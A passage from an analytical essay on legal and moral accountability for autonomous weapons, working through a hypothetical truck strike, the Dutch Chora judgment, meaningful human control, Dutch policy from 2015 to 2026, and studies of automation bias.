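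After these replies, Sparrow still has a strong case, but only against a kind of weapon that nobody has built. He says that the autonomous weapons of his time resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray. The classifier in the truck case is similar, provided the supplier fixed its settings before delivery. Nobody could interpret its weights, but someone could have tested it on a thousand pictures of trucks and counted the mistakes. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee the outcome of any single case. That standard is too strict, because we expect gunners to know how widely their shells scatter before they fire near a village, even though they cannot say where each shell will land.

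Sparrow's argument is stronger against human oversight as a remedy. He concedes that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expects the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to remove people from the decision, and he doubts that we can blame a pilot who relied on false information from software. The operator in the truck case was in a similar position, with ten seconds to decide and a label supplied by the classifier.

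### The operator

Courts apply rules that specify what a prosecutor or claimant must prove, without having to decide whether blame in general is fair. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines these rules. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded the study, which was written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In a post for the ICRC (2023), the SIPRI researchers called the neglect of the subject "a major gap in policy conversation".

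The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains in *War Torts* (2016) that under international law and most national law, a person commits a war crime only if they act "willfully", which means intentionally or recklessly, depending on the crime. In her examples, an autonomous weapon sinks a cruise ship or shoots down a passenger jet. Either would look like a war crime, but Crootof argues that no one can or should face criminal liability if no human acted intentionally or recklessly.

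Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. They use the term *dolus eventualis* for the state of mind of someone who foresees a harmful result and accepts the risk. AIV and CAVV think it is arguable that this is already enough under international criminal law, so that a court could convict operators who "envisage and accept the risk of civilians being attacked". Bo and colleagues treat the question as unresolved and expect unpredictable weapons to revive the dispute. Negligence, or failing to take due care, is not enough for a war crime, but Dutch criminal law punishes it in some cases as *culpa*, for example in culpable homicide.

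For the operator in the truck case, everything therefore depends on what happened during the ten seconds.

| What the operator did | State of mind | Possible criminal liability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a civilian truck and let the attack continue | Intent or knowledge | War crime |
| Thought it might well be a truck and took the chance | Recklessness | Arguably a war crime |
| Looked away and never checked the image | Negligence | No war crime, but possibly culpable homicide under Dutch law |
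| Checked a blurred image that looked like a launcher | No fault | None |

The third row is a difficult case for international law. An operator who can abort an attack has a duty of precaution, and may well breach it by failing to check the image. But Bo and colleagues point out that breaching this duty is not in itself a crime under international law. An international court therefore could not convict someone who supervises a weapon for the failing they are most likely to commit.

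AIV and CAVV suggest that states could consider extending criminal liability to ordinary or gross negligence, because everyone in the decision-making chain might then pay more attention to the risks. But operators who fear prison for a moment's inattention would also have more reason to hide it, and Dutch interviewees in the Radboud study already doubted that soldiers always report honestly. Liability for negligence also does not help when the weapon's design gave the operator no time to be careful. The advisory bodies call it "morally indefensible" to convict an operator for a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen.

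### The commander

The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to control the people under them. According to AIV and CAVV, the superior must have had effective control over subordinates, known of their actions and failed to prevent or punish the crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) defines the knowledge requirement more broadly, to include superiors who *should have known*.

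Human Rights Watch argues that the doctrine of command responsibility is poorly suited to fully autonomous weapons, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a robot cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires. The truck case involves a human subordinate, but the same problem arises if the operator committed no crime, because the commander then had no crime to prevent or punish.

AIV and CAVV see more room for prosecution. They think a court can punish superiors who fail to set proper limits on the use of autonomous weapons if this results in wrongful acts, and that superiors may be at fault for making too little effort to find out how the system performs. Commanders may also be liable for their own recklessness if they knowingly activate a weapon whose effects they cannot reasonably predict. This second route seems more promising because it does not depend on a crime by the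 operator or the munition. A prosecutor in the truck case would ask whether the commander knew that the classifier confused trucks with launchers, and how much traffic the unit expected in the 25 square kilometres. A commander who had read a warning about trucks and still chose an area with a busy road would risk conviction, unlike one who had received good test results and chosen an empty plain.

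Military discipline reaches further than criminal law. According to AIV and CAVV, commanders remain responsible under military law for all "actions on the battlefield", even if a subordinate makes a mistake or a machine behaves unexpectedly, and the government can impose disciplinary or administrative sanctions. This comes close to the blank check of Champagne and Tonkens, except that officers accept this responsibility when they accept their rank. Sparrow's objection to punishing people for what they could not control also applies here, although a reprimand is easier to justify than a prison sentence.

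Experts also disagree about whether to single out the commander. Bo and colleagues report one view that the law requires a single person, such as the commander, to answer for the decision to use the weapon and every legal judgement it involves, and another that a state can spread those judgements over the whole chain of command. Under the first view, investigators know who must answer for the decision. Spreading the judgements is closer to how armies select targets, but it makes it harder to tell whose failure mattered. If a planner underestimated the traffic, a tester left trucks out of the tests and the operator hesitated, each may have contributed to the deaths without committing a crime.

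### The developer

A programmer who makes a weapon operate in violation of the laws of war may be liable as an accessory. AIV and CAVV add that the programmer need not have wanted a violation if he or she acted recklessly, knowingly took risks or was grossly negligent. But they call the criminal liability of developers controversial and see practical obstacles. A malfunction often results from a combination of design choices, human error and battlefield circumstances, and developers work at the start of a weapon's life, far from where it is used. An accessory also ordinarily has to assist somebody else's crime. If neither the operator nor the commander committed one, it is unclear what crime the programmer assisted.

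Among the supplier's staff, prosecutors would have the strongest case against an engineer who knew about the confusion with trucks and kept quiet. They would still have to show how much she knew about the intended use. A team that forgot to include trucks in its tests has been careless, which is a matter for civil law.

Civil claims do not require intent, so under product liability a claimant may be able to recover damages from a developer that was even slightly negligent. The claim fails in principle if nobody could have foreseen the malfunction. In the truck case, this condition favours the relatives. Civilian trucks are common on roads and somewhat resemble the vehicles that carry missiles, so a supplier could hardly call the mistake unforeseeable.

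The relatives might never get the supplier into court. The Future of Life Institute contrasts weapons with self-driving cars, for which companies such as Volvo intend to accept liability for accidental harm even when they are not at fault. "You don't really have liability in war," says Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology whom the institute quotes. He notes that the American military could sue a supplier over a bad product. In the truck case, the ministry would have a contract to rely on, but the relatives would have to bring a claim against a foreign company over software they have never seen.

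### The state

A state is responsible under international law when an act or omission breaches one of its international obligations and the law attributes that conduct to the state. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001 in articles that lawyers widely regard as binding custom. The articles do not themselves require fault or damage, although a particular obligation may. Unless the obligation requires intent, a claimant need not prove that anyone intended the deaths an autonomous weapon caused.

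The Dutch operator's conduct is easy to attribute to the state because the armed forces are a state organ, but the foreign supplier's is harder. Bo and colleagues explain that a private company's conduct counts as the state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. Even so, a state that buys a badly tested classifier may breach its own duties by skipping the weapon's legal review or doing it poorly, or by failing to take measures to prevent violations by the companies it works with.

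The second of these is a duty of due diligence, under which a state must make every reasonable effort towards a goal but need not guarantee the result. AIV and CAVV stress that a state can breach such a duty before any damage occurs. If the Netherlands bought the munition without checking whether the software could be used lawfully, it may have been in breach before the unit launched one. Bo and colleagues are less optimistic about enforcement, because the content of the duty is vague and states need not disclose how they carry out their reviews. Another state will also rarely make a claim over a poor review, because the review alone has injured nobody.

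Even after four deaths, it is uncertain whether the state has broken the law. State responsibility does not require a guilty mind, but it does require a breach. Bo and colleagues say that one of the main unsettled questions is when unintended harm amounts to a violation. If the unit reasonably believed that it was attacking a launcher, the state can argue that nobody breached the rule of distinction and that the deaths were a tragic mistake.

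When a breach occurs, AIV and CAVV prefer claims against the state to claims against individuals for three reasons. States can afford to compensate victims. The prospect of liability makes states more careful throughout development, purchase and use. Claimants also don't have to prove intent.

### The bombing of Chora

The judgment of the District Court of The Hague on an air strike in Afghanistan shows how a civil claim against the Dutch state works. F-16s dropped conventional guided bombs on targets that people had chosen. On 16 June 2007, a large Taliban force attacked the Chora valley in Uruzgan, where Dutch soldiers served under NATO. By evening the Taliban had pushed the Dutch and their allies back to an area of about four square kilometres. The Dutch commander decided to stay and fight, partly because he feared that the Taliban would kill civilians who had sided with the government.

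That night, aircraft dropped 28 guided bombs, 18 of them on six or seven *qualas* (walled residential compounds). Bombs hit quala 4131 at 3.10, 3.32 and 3.43 a.m. Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan* reports 18 deaths in that compound, while Prakken d'Oliveira, the claimants' law firm, counts at least 15. Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state for breaching the rule of distinction.

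The court asked whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have decided on the attack. According to the translated extracts in Bamnios, in *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*, the evidence consisted of little more than this:

- A Dutch map showed enemy units in the area around the compound at 6.58 on the morning before the bombing.
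- Around noon that day, a platoon came under fire from more or less the direction of the compound.
- The compound stood at a strategic point near a narrow passage and a dry riverbed.
- A report on the strike described the compound as an enemy firing position that "own troops in front" had identified.

Just Security adds that soldiers reported the noon attack to their command post but nobody entered it in a log. The state conceded that these facts could not justify a bombing about fifteen hours later. It argued that there must also have been intelligence about Taliban leaders inside the compound, and that not all intelligence had been recorded.

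The court rejected this argument. Once the relatives had claimed that the Taliban did not fight from the compound, the state had to explain as precisely as possible why the commander thought otherwise. The court demanded this precision because the military had deliberately bombed a home, hours after the fighting had died down. The state did not claim to know that the intelligence had existed, or to be keeping its content secret to protect informants. On 23 November 2022, the court therefore *assumed* that the commander had lacked sufficient grounds, and ruled that the bombing was unlawful and that the state must pay damages. It expressly did not find that the compound was civilian or that anyone had committed a war crime.

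The state thus lost the case because records were missing, although the Dutch defence ministry, the UN mission in Afghanistan and the Afghan human rights commission had all concluded that the Dutch troops followed the laws of war in the battle. NATO's commander in Afghanistan had raised doubts, after an inquiry, about attacks on targets that nobody could observe directly, but his superiors overruled him. Dutch prosecutors then saw no need for further investigation. The civil claim succeeded even though there was no criminal case, because a prosecutor has to prove guilt, whereas the court in The Hague required the state to explain its actions.

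The Dutch government did not appeal the judgment. In a letter to parliament of 3 February 2023, the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2023) wrote that it had no further information to show that the compound was a military target. Minister Kajsa Ollongren said this was the decisive reason she accepted the judgment. She promised that soldiers would get better support in recording decisions on future missions. The judgment became final, but the amount of compensation still had to be settled.

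In the Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022), Marten Zwanenburg, a Dutch professor of military law, criticises the court for not explaining which information soldiers can reasonably be expected to record during combat. He thinks the judgment places a heavy burden on the state to record and keep such information. He also thinks the court said too little about attribution. The judgment does not make clear that all the aircraft were Dutch, and they flew under a British general in NATO's regional command. The court relied on the parties' agreement that the Netherlands kept full command over its troops and could veto their use.

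His first criticism has some merit, since a lawful attack with poor records would have led to the same result. But the relatives could not have known what the commander knew. If they had carried the burden of proof, the state would have benefited from the gaps in its own records. The relatives won damages but did not learn why the commander chose their home. The court dismissed their separate claim that the European Convention on Human Rights entitled them to a proper investigation, because it found that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over the area under the Convention.

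If a Dutch court took the same approach to the truck case, the state would have to explain why a reasonable commander could treat the object as a launcher. Because no commander made that judgement about this truck, the state would instead have to justify trusting the classifier, with test results, the reasons for choosing the area and a record of what the operator saw. Bo and colleagues note that digital logs could make conduct easier to trace than with ordinary weapons, while opaque software could make it harder. A saved image of the truck might have settled in minutes the kind of question that the court in the Chora case could not settle after fifteen years, though it might equally have proved the relatives right.

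### Liability without fault

After considering each candidate, AIV and CAVV concluded in 2021 that it is "quite possible that nobody can be held legally liable" for the harm, because each person may have done their own part properly. This conclusion concerns individuals, and the state may still be responsible. It supports a modest version of the responsibility gap, which can arise in law without the advanced machines Sparrow had in mind, because many people each did a small part of the work. The two bodies recommend a culture of shared responsibility along the chain of decision, with guidelines, verification tools and certification, but warn against dividing the work among too many people.

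AIV and CAVV propose a stronger form of liability for the state, strict liability, under which it pays for damage even if it took every precaution and broke no rule. They intend this particularly for technical defects and design flaws. Space treaties already impose strict liability for damage from some permitted activities. AIV and CAVV consider it ethically appropriate for the state to bear the risk of malfunctions, and expect that it would then demand higher quality from developers. They would exempt lawful attacks on military targets, and acknowledge that the scheme would require a new treaty.

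Crootof approaches the problem through tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with compensation for harm. Just as the Industrial Revolution encouraged modern tort law, she argues, autonomous weapons create a need for "war torts". *War Torts* defines these as serious violations of international humanitarian law that make a state responsible. Criminal law would remain available for people who acted wilfully. In a second article, also titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) objects that under existing law nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer, and she proposes an international scheme to change that.

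These proposals differ in what they would do for the victims, as three versions of the truck case show.

| Version of the truck case | Existing state responsibility | Proposed strict liability | War torts as defined in 2016 | War torts as widened in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit ignored a warning that the classifier confuses trucks with launchers | Yes, if this breached the laws of war | Yes | Yes, if the violation is serious | Yes |
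| Everyone acted reasonably and the classifier failed | Uncertain | Yes | Only if the strike still counts as a serious violation | Yes |
| The munition hit a real launcher and lawfully killed four civilians nearby | No | No | No | Yes |

Strict liability would make the most difference in the middle row. The relatives would have a right to compensation instead of depending on the ministry's goodwill. They would no longer need to prove what the commander knew, and lost records would matter less. But a state that pays automatically has less reason to explain itself. A treaty could prevent this by requiring an investigation as well as payment. The distinction between the second and third rows is also hard to defend to the families, whose loss is the same in both.

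The government neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. The ministers of foreign affairs and defence, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), acknowledged in their reply to parliament of 17 June 2022 that strict responsibility was not part of existing international law in this context. They referred to the SIPRI study, then under way, and promised to explore options for state responsibility and include them in the Dutch contribution to the international debate. As for individuals, they wrote that national courts are mainly responsible for trying international crimes, with the International Criminal Court as a backstop, and that people or companies involved in any stage of a weapon's life may face civil claims or prosecution.

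SIPRI published the study four months later. It deals with responsibility for *violations*, so harm caused without breaking the law is outside its main question, and none of its three recommendations is to introduce strict liability. Bo and colleagues urge states to clarify who must do what under existing law, to share information about their weapon reviews and investigations, and to set concrete limits and standards of care for everyone involved. It is unclear whether the Dutch government pursued strict liability any further after 2022. Without such a rule, relatives who sue over a malfunction that was nobody's fault still have to persuade a court that somebody broke the law.

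## Human control and human judgement

Many people think accountability requires control, because it seems unfair to make people answer for something they could not influence. If they could not have acted differently, questioning them uncovers no mistake and punishing them changes nothing. On this view, an army that wants someone to answer for an attack must leave someone in control of it.

This reasoning applies well to blame but less well to the duty to explain, since a minister must answer to parliament even for errors made far down the hierarchy. An accountable person must have controlled some decision that mattered, but that decision may come long before the attack, such as when a commander chooses the weapon and the area. Control also does not produce accountability if no one keeps records or asks questions.

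The inference is most dangerous when the human's control is only nominal. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame despite having had little real control, which protects the system and its makers. If an army gives an operator ten seconds to veto a system's decision, it can blame the operator for the outcome, whether or not the operator could use the veto. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, with "meaningful" intended to exclude such arrangements.

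### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define what makes control meaningful. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and if that way of deciding responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people and machines working together, and set two conditions:

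- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: what the system does can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Tracing links responsibility to an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack.

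A Goalkeeper firing at a missile can therefore be under meaningful human control even though no sailor picks the target. The crew wants to stop missiles and spare everything else. At sea, an object that flies fast and straight at the ship is very probably a missile, so a gun that responds to speed and course tracks the crew's reasons well. Tracking would fail if friendly aircraft flew similar courses nearby, as in the Patriot accident of 2003. Tracing also succeeds if the officer who switches on the automatic mode knows what the gun will fire at and accepts responsibility for using it.

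The truck case is harder. The munition responded to the shape of a vehicle when it should have responded to the presence of four civilians. One error does not prove that tracking failed, because a careful soldier can also misjudge an object. Tracking depends on how the munition behaves across many similar situations, so investigators would need to know how often the classifier mistakes trucks for launchers on roads like these.

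Tracing may fail even if the unit and the supplier together know everything relevant. Suppose an engineer knows that the munition can mistake trucks for targets, and the commander knows that trucks use the road. Neither can foresee the mistaken strike alone, so nobody has the understanding that tracing requires until the engineer's warning reaches the commander. This is the theory's most useful result because it identifies a failure that an army can fix without changing the munition.

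However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how reliably a weapon must respond to reasons, or how much an officer must understand about a neural network. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same munition meets both conditions.

### Dutch policy from 2015 to 2022

The two Dutch advisory bodies centred their 2015 advice on meaningful human control. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop after launch, but held that it could still be under meaningful human control because people would choose the characteristics of the targets, decide to launch and assess the results. They called this process of human decisions the "wider loop".

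The cabinet of the time agreed. It stated its position most clearly in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), the House of Representatives' record of written questions and answers on the advice. The cabinet said that the phase of selecting and attacking targets can in principle be autonomous if people have enough control before and after it and the use of the weapon is lawful. It added that, with the technology of the time, an army could lawfully use such a weapon in very few scenarios. The cabinet rejected weapons outside human control but opposed a moratorium, which it considered unachievable.

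Several parties thought this was too permissive:

- The Labour Party (PvdA) asked whether "autonomous" did not simply mean "without meaningful human control", and whether the wider loop stretched the idea of control too far.
- GroenLinks, the green party, wanted a person at least to supervise every attack, and called for a ban on autonomous weapons.
- The Socialist Party (SP) asked about a weapon that stays in the air for a long time while the situation below it changes.
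- D66, a liberal party, put forward an objection from the peace organisation PAX, which warned that preset criteria can quickly become outdated in war and endanger civilians.

The cabinet replied that a commander who expects relevant changes should not launch the weapon. It wrote that it could not draw an exact boundary because every situation is different. The reply answers the objection only to the extent that commanders can predict such changes. It also means that a later inquiry should examine the commander's forecast.

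Two years later, Blok and Bijleveld-Schouten (2018), the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, restated the principle in terms of responsibility when they told parliament that people must always remain responsible and liable for the use of weapons, even as weapons gain more autonomous functions. The principle leaves open how to keep people responsible for a weapon they can no longer influence.

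In 2021 AIV and CAVV took a stricter position, writing that a weapon which selects and attacks targets "without the possibility of human intervention" lacks meaningful human control. A munition that nobody can recall could therefore satisfy the 2015 advice but not the 2021 advice. The two bodies call their demand for a ban on fully autonomous weapons the most important difference between the reports, and justify this demand by the growth in activity and investment since 2015. They also wrote that an informed decision requires a minimum understanding of the information, the context and the machine's limits.

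In the government's reply of 17 June 2022, Hoekstra and Ollongren accepted the recommendation for a ban "in full". They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted to clarify existing law but were unwilling to embrace a ban. They attached two reservations. The ban must not be so broad that it covers the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, which they consider vital to national security, nor so narrow that it has no practical effect. The armed forces must also remain free to study fully autonomous weapons with allies, because an adversary might use them.

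The ministers refused to endorse a specific definition of meaningful human control, arguing that the necessary degree of control varies with the situation. They made preserving human judgement the main aim of the ban and treated control as a means to it. Their reason was that the laws of war place the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution on the people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack, and a machine cannot take over those duties.

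Whether control or judgement takes priority affects which weapons are acceptable. An operator can press a stop button without judging anything, while a commander can judge an attack carefully and then launch a munition that cannot be recalled. The second case may be acceptable if judgement takes priority, but it would fail the advisers' 2021 test. The government therefore accepted a ban on fully autonomous weapons while leaving some doubt about which weapons the ban covers. This flexibility is sensible for a navy that depends on the Goalkeeper, but a future minister could use it to defend almost any weapon by pointing to a careful decision somewhere in the process.

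### The advisers' criteria

In the 2022 letter, Hoekstra and Ollongren called the advisers' criteria for human control a good basis for regulation. The criteria are the nature of the target, how long the weapon operates, the area it covers, the circumstances, and the interaction between human and machine.

| Criterion | Goalkeeper against a missile at sea | Truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A fast incoming missile, which few objects resemble | A launcher, which a civilian truck may resemble |
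| Duration | Seconds for each engagement | A search of 30 minutes |
| Area | The space around one ship | 25 square kilometres |
| Circumstances | Open water with few or no civilians | Roads with an unknown number of civilians |
| Interaction | A trained crew supervises the gun and can switch it off | One operator has ten seconds and the classifier's label |

The munition does worse on every criterion. Nobody has weighted the criteria, so they cannot show how much a short search makes up for a busy road. But a commander can act on them before launch, for example by limiting the search to five minutes over an empty plain, and an investigator can later compare the actual duration and area with the order. Officers can write such limits into an order much more easily than a requirement for "meaningful" control.

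### The charge of naivety

By early 2026 some members of parliament worried more about restricting the Dutch forces than about losing control. Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026) records a committee debate on 28 January in which Erkens, of the conservative-liberal VVD, called the focus on human control praiseworthy but warned against naivety. He said Russia and Ukraine both use AI to guide loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target) through the last stretch of their flight, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. He also cited a warning from the German company Helsing that swarms that decide faster than any human might be months away. He asked whether the Netherlands was needlessly holding back its own companies.

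Van Lanschot, of the Christian Democratic CDA, took the opposite position and said that there must be a human in the loop. Ruben Brekelmans, defence minister in the previous cabinet, took a position between the two. He said that there were no specific international rules on military AI and that Dutch law did not restrict companies more than the laws of adversaries did. He wanted international agreements so that states could confront those who broke them, although he had no doubt that adversaries would break them. He did not think the Netherlands should accept rules that left it behind its adversaries.

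Erkens's first example requires giving up little control. If a soldier picks a tank and the software only keeps the munition on course after the link fails, a person has still selected the target. The swarm is a better example, because an operator cannot approve hundreds of attacks within seconds. It is an argument against requiring a human to approve every attack, but a much weaker one against limits on targets, time and area, because a munition can store those limits in case it loses contact. Even if an adversary ignores the rules, the Netherlands still has a duty to spare civilians.

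The present cabinet took office after the debate. Defence Minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius belongs to Erkens's party and State Secretary Boswijk to Van Lanschot's, two parties that disagreed about human control in January. In its plans for more unmanned systems, the cabinet says that people remain the core of the armed forces' fighting power. The Netherlands is also studying Ukraine's use of drones to inform its own production and innovation. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026) told parliament in May that this work is separate from A1, an AI centre that Ukraine set up with British support. These plans set the direction of investment but do not specify how much control a person must keep over each weapon.

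### Control at the attack, or across the process

In *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019), a dissertation at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Merel Ekelhof studied how armed forces select targets in practice and found that control is spread over many people. This finding challenges the assumption in much of the public debate that control belongs to the person who watches the target and decides whether to fire. An F-16 pilot who drops a guided bomb through cloud may never see the planned target, and relies on analysts who identified the building, lawyers who assessed it and planners who estimated the harm to civilians. The Dutch government lists the dissertation among the studies of human control that it has funded.

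If such a pilot has little control over distinction and proportionality, a rule requiring one person to have full control at the moment of attack would prohibit many ordinary air strikes. Ekelhof therefore argues that states should examine the whole targeting process. This fits the Dutch idea of the wider loop and explains how a military lawyer far from the battlefield can contribute to human control.

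As the Socialist Party pointed out in 2016, control spread over a process loses value as time passes. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour crosses an area 5 kilometres wide in six minutes, so the through traffic could change completely about five times during a half-hour search. Planners may have counted every vehicle before launch and still know nothing about the truck that the munition hit. This is much less of a problem for a planned strike on a bridge, because the bridge does not move.

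Ekelhof accurately describes how armies share control, but this does not establish who must answer when that control fails. The commander who launches the munition seems the natural person to hold accountable, provided the analysts and lawyers tell the commander what they know and what they doubt.

Control at the moment of attack has the clear advantage of using the latest information. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. NATO's principle of governability similarly includes the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Control at this stage works only if the operator can see the relevant facts and has time to think. A commander should therefore want control both before and during the attack for a long search over a busy area, while good decisions beforehand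 may be enough for a few seconds of missile defence.

### Orders given in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt extends the idea of control before the attack. She proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders decide without time pressure what a weapon may do later. She compares it to an advance care directive, which tells doctors what treatment patients would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

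Her proposal addresses three situations in which a human observer is of little use. Each calls for a different kind of preparation:

- When many systems operate in parallel, as in a swarm, staff run them through simulations at high speed and show commanders the range of outcomes and risks.
- When a system acts too fast to follow, a simulation slows it down so that people can work through each decision.
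- When a system does almost nothing for days, as on a long underwater patrol, a simulation speeds it up so that people stay attentive and can judge its behaviour.

The people who sign the directive would first work with the system in training, trials and exercises. They would need enough experience to be confident that it can identify legitimate targets, and they would know that they will be held accountable for its use. After an incident, lawyers could compare the system's actions with the directive.

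For the munition in the truck case, a directive might limit the search to roads that the unit had observed that morning and forbid attacks on vehicles close to a village. It might also require the munition to abandon an attack whenever the operator does not respond. This last rule would have saved the four civilians, because the operator's silence would have counted as a refusal, whereas in the original design it counts as permission. However, a jammed link would then also stop the munition from attacking, which is what Erkens wanted to avoid.

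The medical comparison has a weak point, because patients who sign a directive accept risks to themselves, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of other people. A commander's directive can therefore be evidence of careful thought, but it cannot supply the consent that does much to justify a medical directive. Devitt does not propose specific legal requirements or limits, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for such a contract. A directive also cannot cover behaviour that nobody saw in the simulations.

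### Measuring the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University offer a way to measure how much a person adds to decisions made with a machine. Their article *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2020) presents what they call the ResQu model. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when an outcome is certain, and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. In the simplest case, the formula is:

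human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the final outcome and Y is the classification the machine proposes. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once that person knows Y. The human share is 0 if the machine's classification always determines the outcome, and 1 if it gives no information about the outcome.

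Suppose the munition's classifier examines 100 vehicles and labels 50 as launchers and 50 as other vehicles. The munition never attacks the second group. The operator can veto attacks only on the first group, and vetoes one of the 50.

1. For the 50 other vehicles, the outcome is certain once the label is known, so their entropy is 0.
2. For the 50 supposed launchers, the chance of a veto is 0.02. The entropy is −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98, which is about 0.14.
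3. Each group makes up half of the cases, so H(Z | Y) is half of 0.14, or about 0.07.
4. The munition attacks 49 of the 100 vehicles, so H(Z) is almost exactly 1.
5. The human share is about 0.07 / 1, or 7%.

| Vetoes out of 50 proposed attacks | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 25 | 62% |

In principle the operator could have stopped every attack, but the outcome almost always depended on the machine's label. Douer and Meyer conclude that people's share in the outcome is often low even when they perform major functions, so a general policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading. Their two later laboratory experiments found that the model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how responsible they felt.

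An operator's share may be low because the operator is passive or because the classifier is excellent. An expert who correctly stops the single bad attack scores 7%, while an operator who vetoes half of the attacks by tossing a coin scores 62%. The formula also describes an average over many decisions. An operator who recognises a civilian truck and does not stop the attack deserves full blame for the resulting deaths, whatever the average. The model is best used as a warning. If operators almost never disagree with a system, the army should test whether they would notice its mistakes.

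### Do operators notice the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can lead people to miss a problem that the machine fails to report, or to follow advice that is wrong. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports both errors in an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

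In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a situation closer to the truck case. In two experiments with 558 participants, people briefly saw images of targets marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their choice in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, no better than guessing.

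The effect is large, but the task was designed to be difficult and the participants were not trained weapon operators. People who are unsure of their memory have some reason to listen to a second opinion. The ten-second veto is similar in this respect, because an operator with a blurred image also has little to go on besides the machine's label.

Experience with AI may help people judge its advice, though the improvement is not steady. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators more trusting of AI. The participants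 came from the general public, so the study cannot show how much knowledge a soldier needs.

A 2025 medical trial suggests that even professionals with some training in AI can be misled by its errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors into two groups. One received correct advice from a language model on every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. The first group scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. The doctors were free to ignore the model and had far more than ten seconds to decide. Diagnosis differs from targeting and the sample was small, but the trial tested qualified people on the kind of decisions they make at work.

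Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* and found that automation bias depends on several factors, including professional expertise and how much effort it takes to check the AI's advice. Active engagement by the user seemed to be the most promising remedy. For a targeting system, this could mean that operators record their own classification before they see the machine's. Ten seconds may be too short for that, so the army would have to change the timing as well as the training.

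These findings weaken the claim that a human veto makes an attack safe. They do not show that a machine alone would do better, because an operator who catches one error in ten still prevents some deaths. In 2021, the advisory bodies recommended that the ministry assess, when buying a system, what its developers had done to reduce automation bias. A useful test would be to insert known errors into exercises and count how many of them the operators stop.

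### ELSA Lab Defence

Dutch researchers are trying to build these concerns into the design of military systems through ELSA Lab Defence, a consortium that includes the research organisation TNO, universities and the Netherlands Defence Academy. The lab's name refers to the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. Its case studies cover autonomous robots, decision-support systems and defence against cognitive warfare, meaning campaigns that try to influence how people think.

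The three cases need different forms of control. A robot on patrol may need limits on where it goes and a person who can stop it. A staff officer who uses decision-support software needs time and independent information to be able to reject its proposals. In cognitive warfare, software that wrongly labels a citizen's post as enemy propaganda can lead officials to interfere with free speech, even though there may be no attack to veto.

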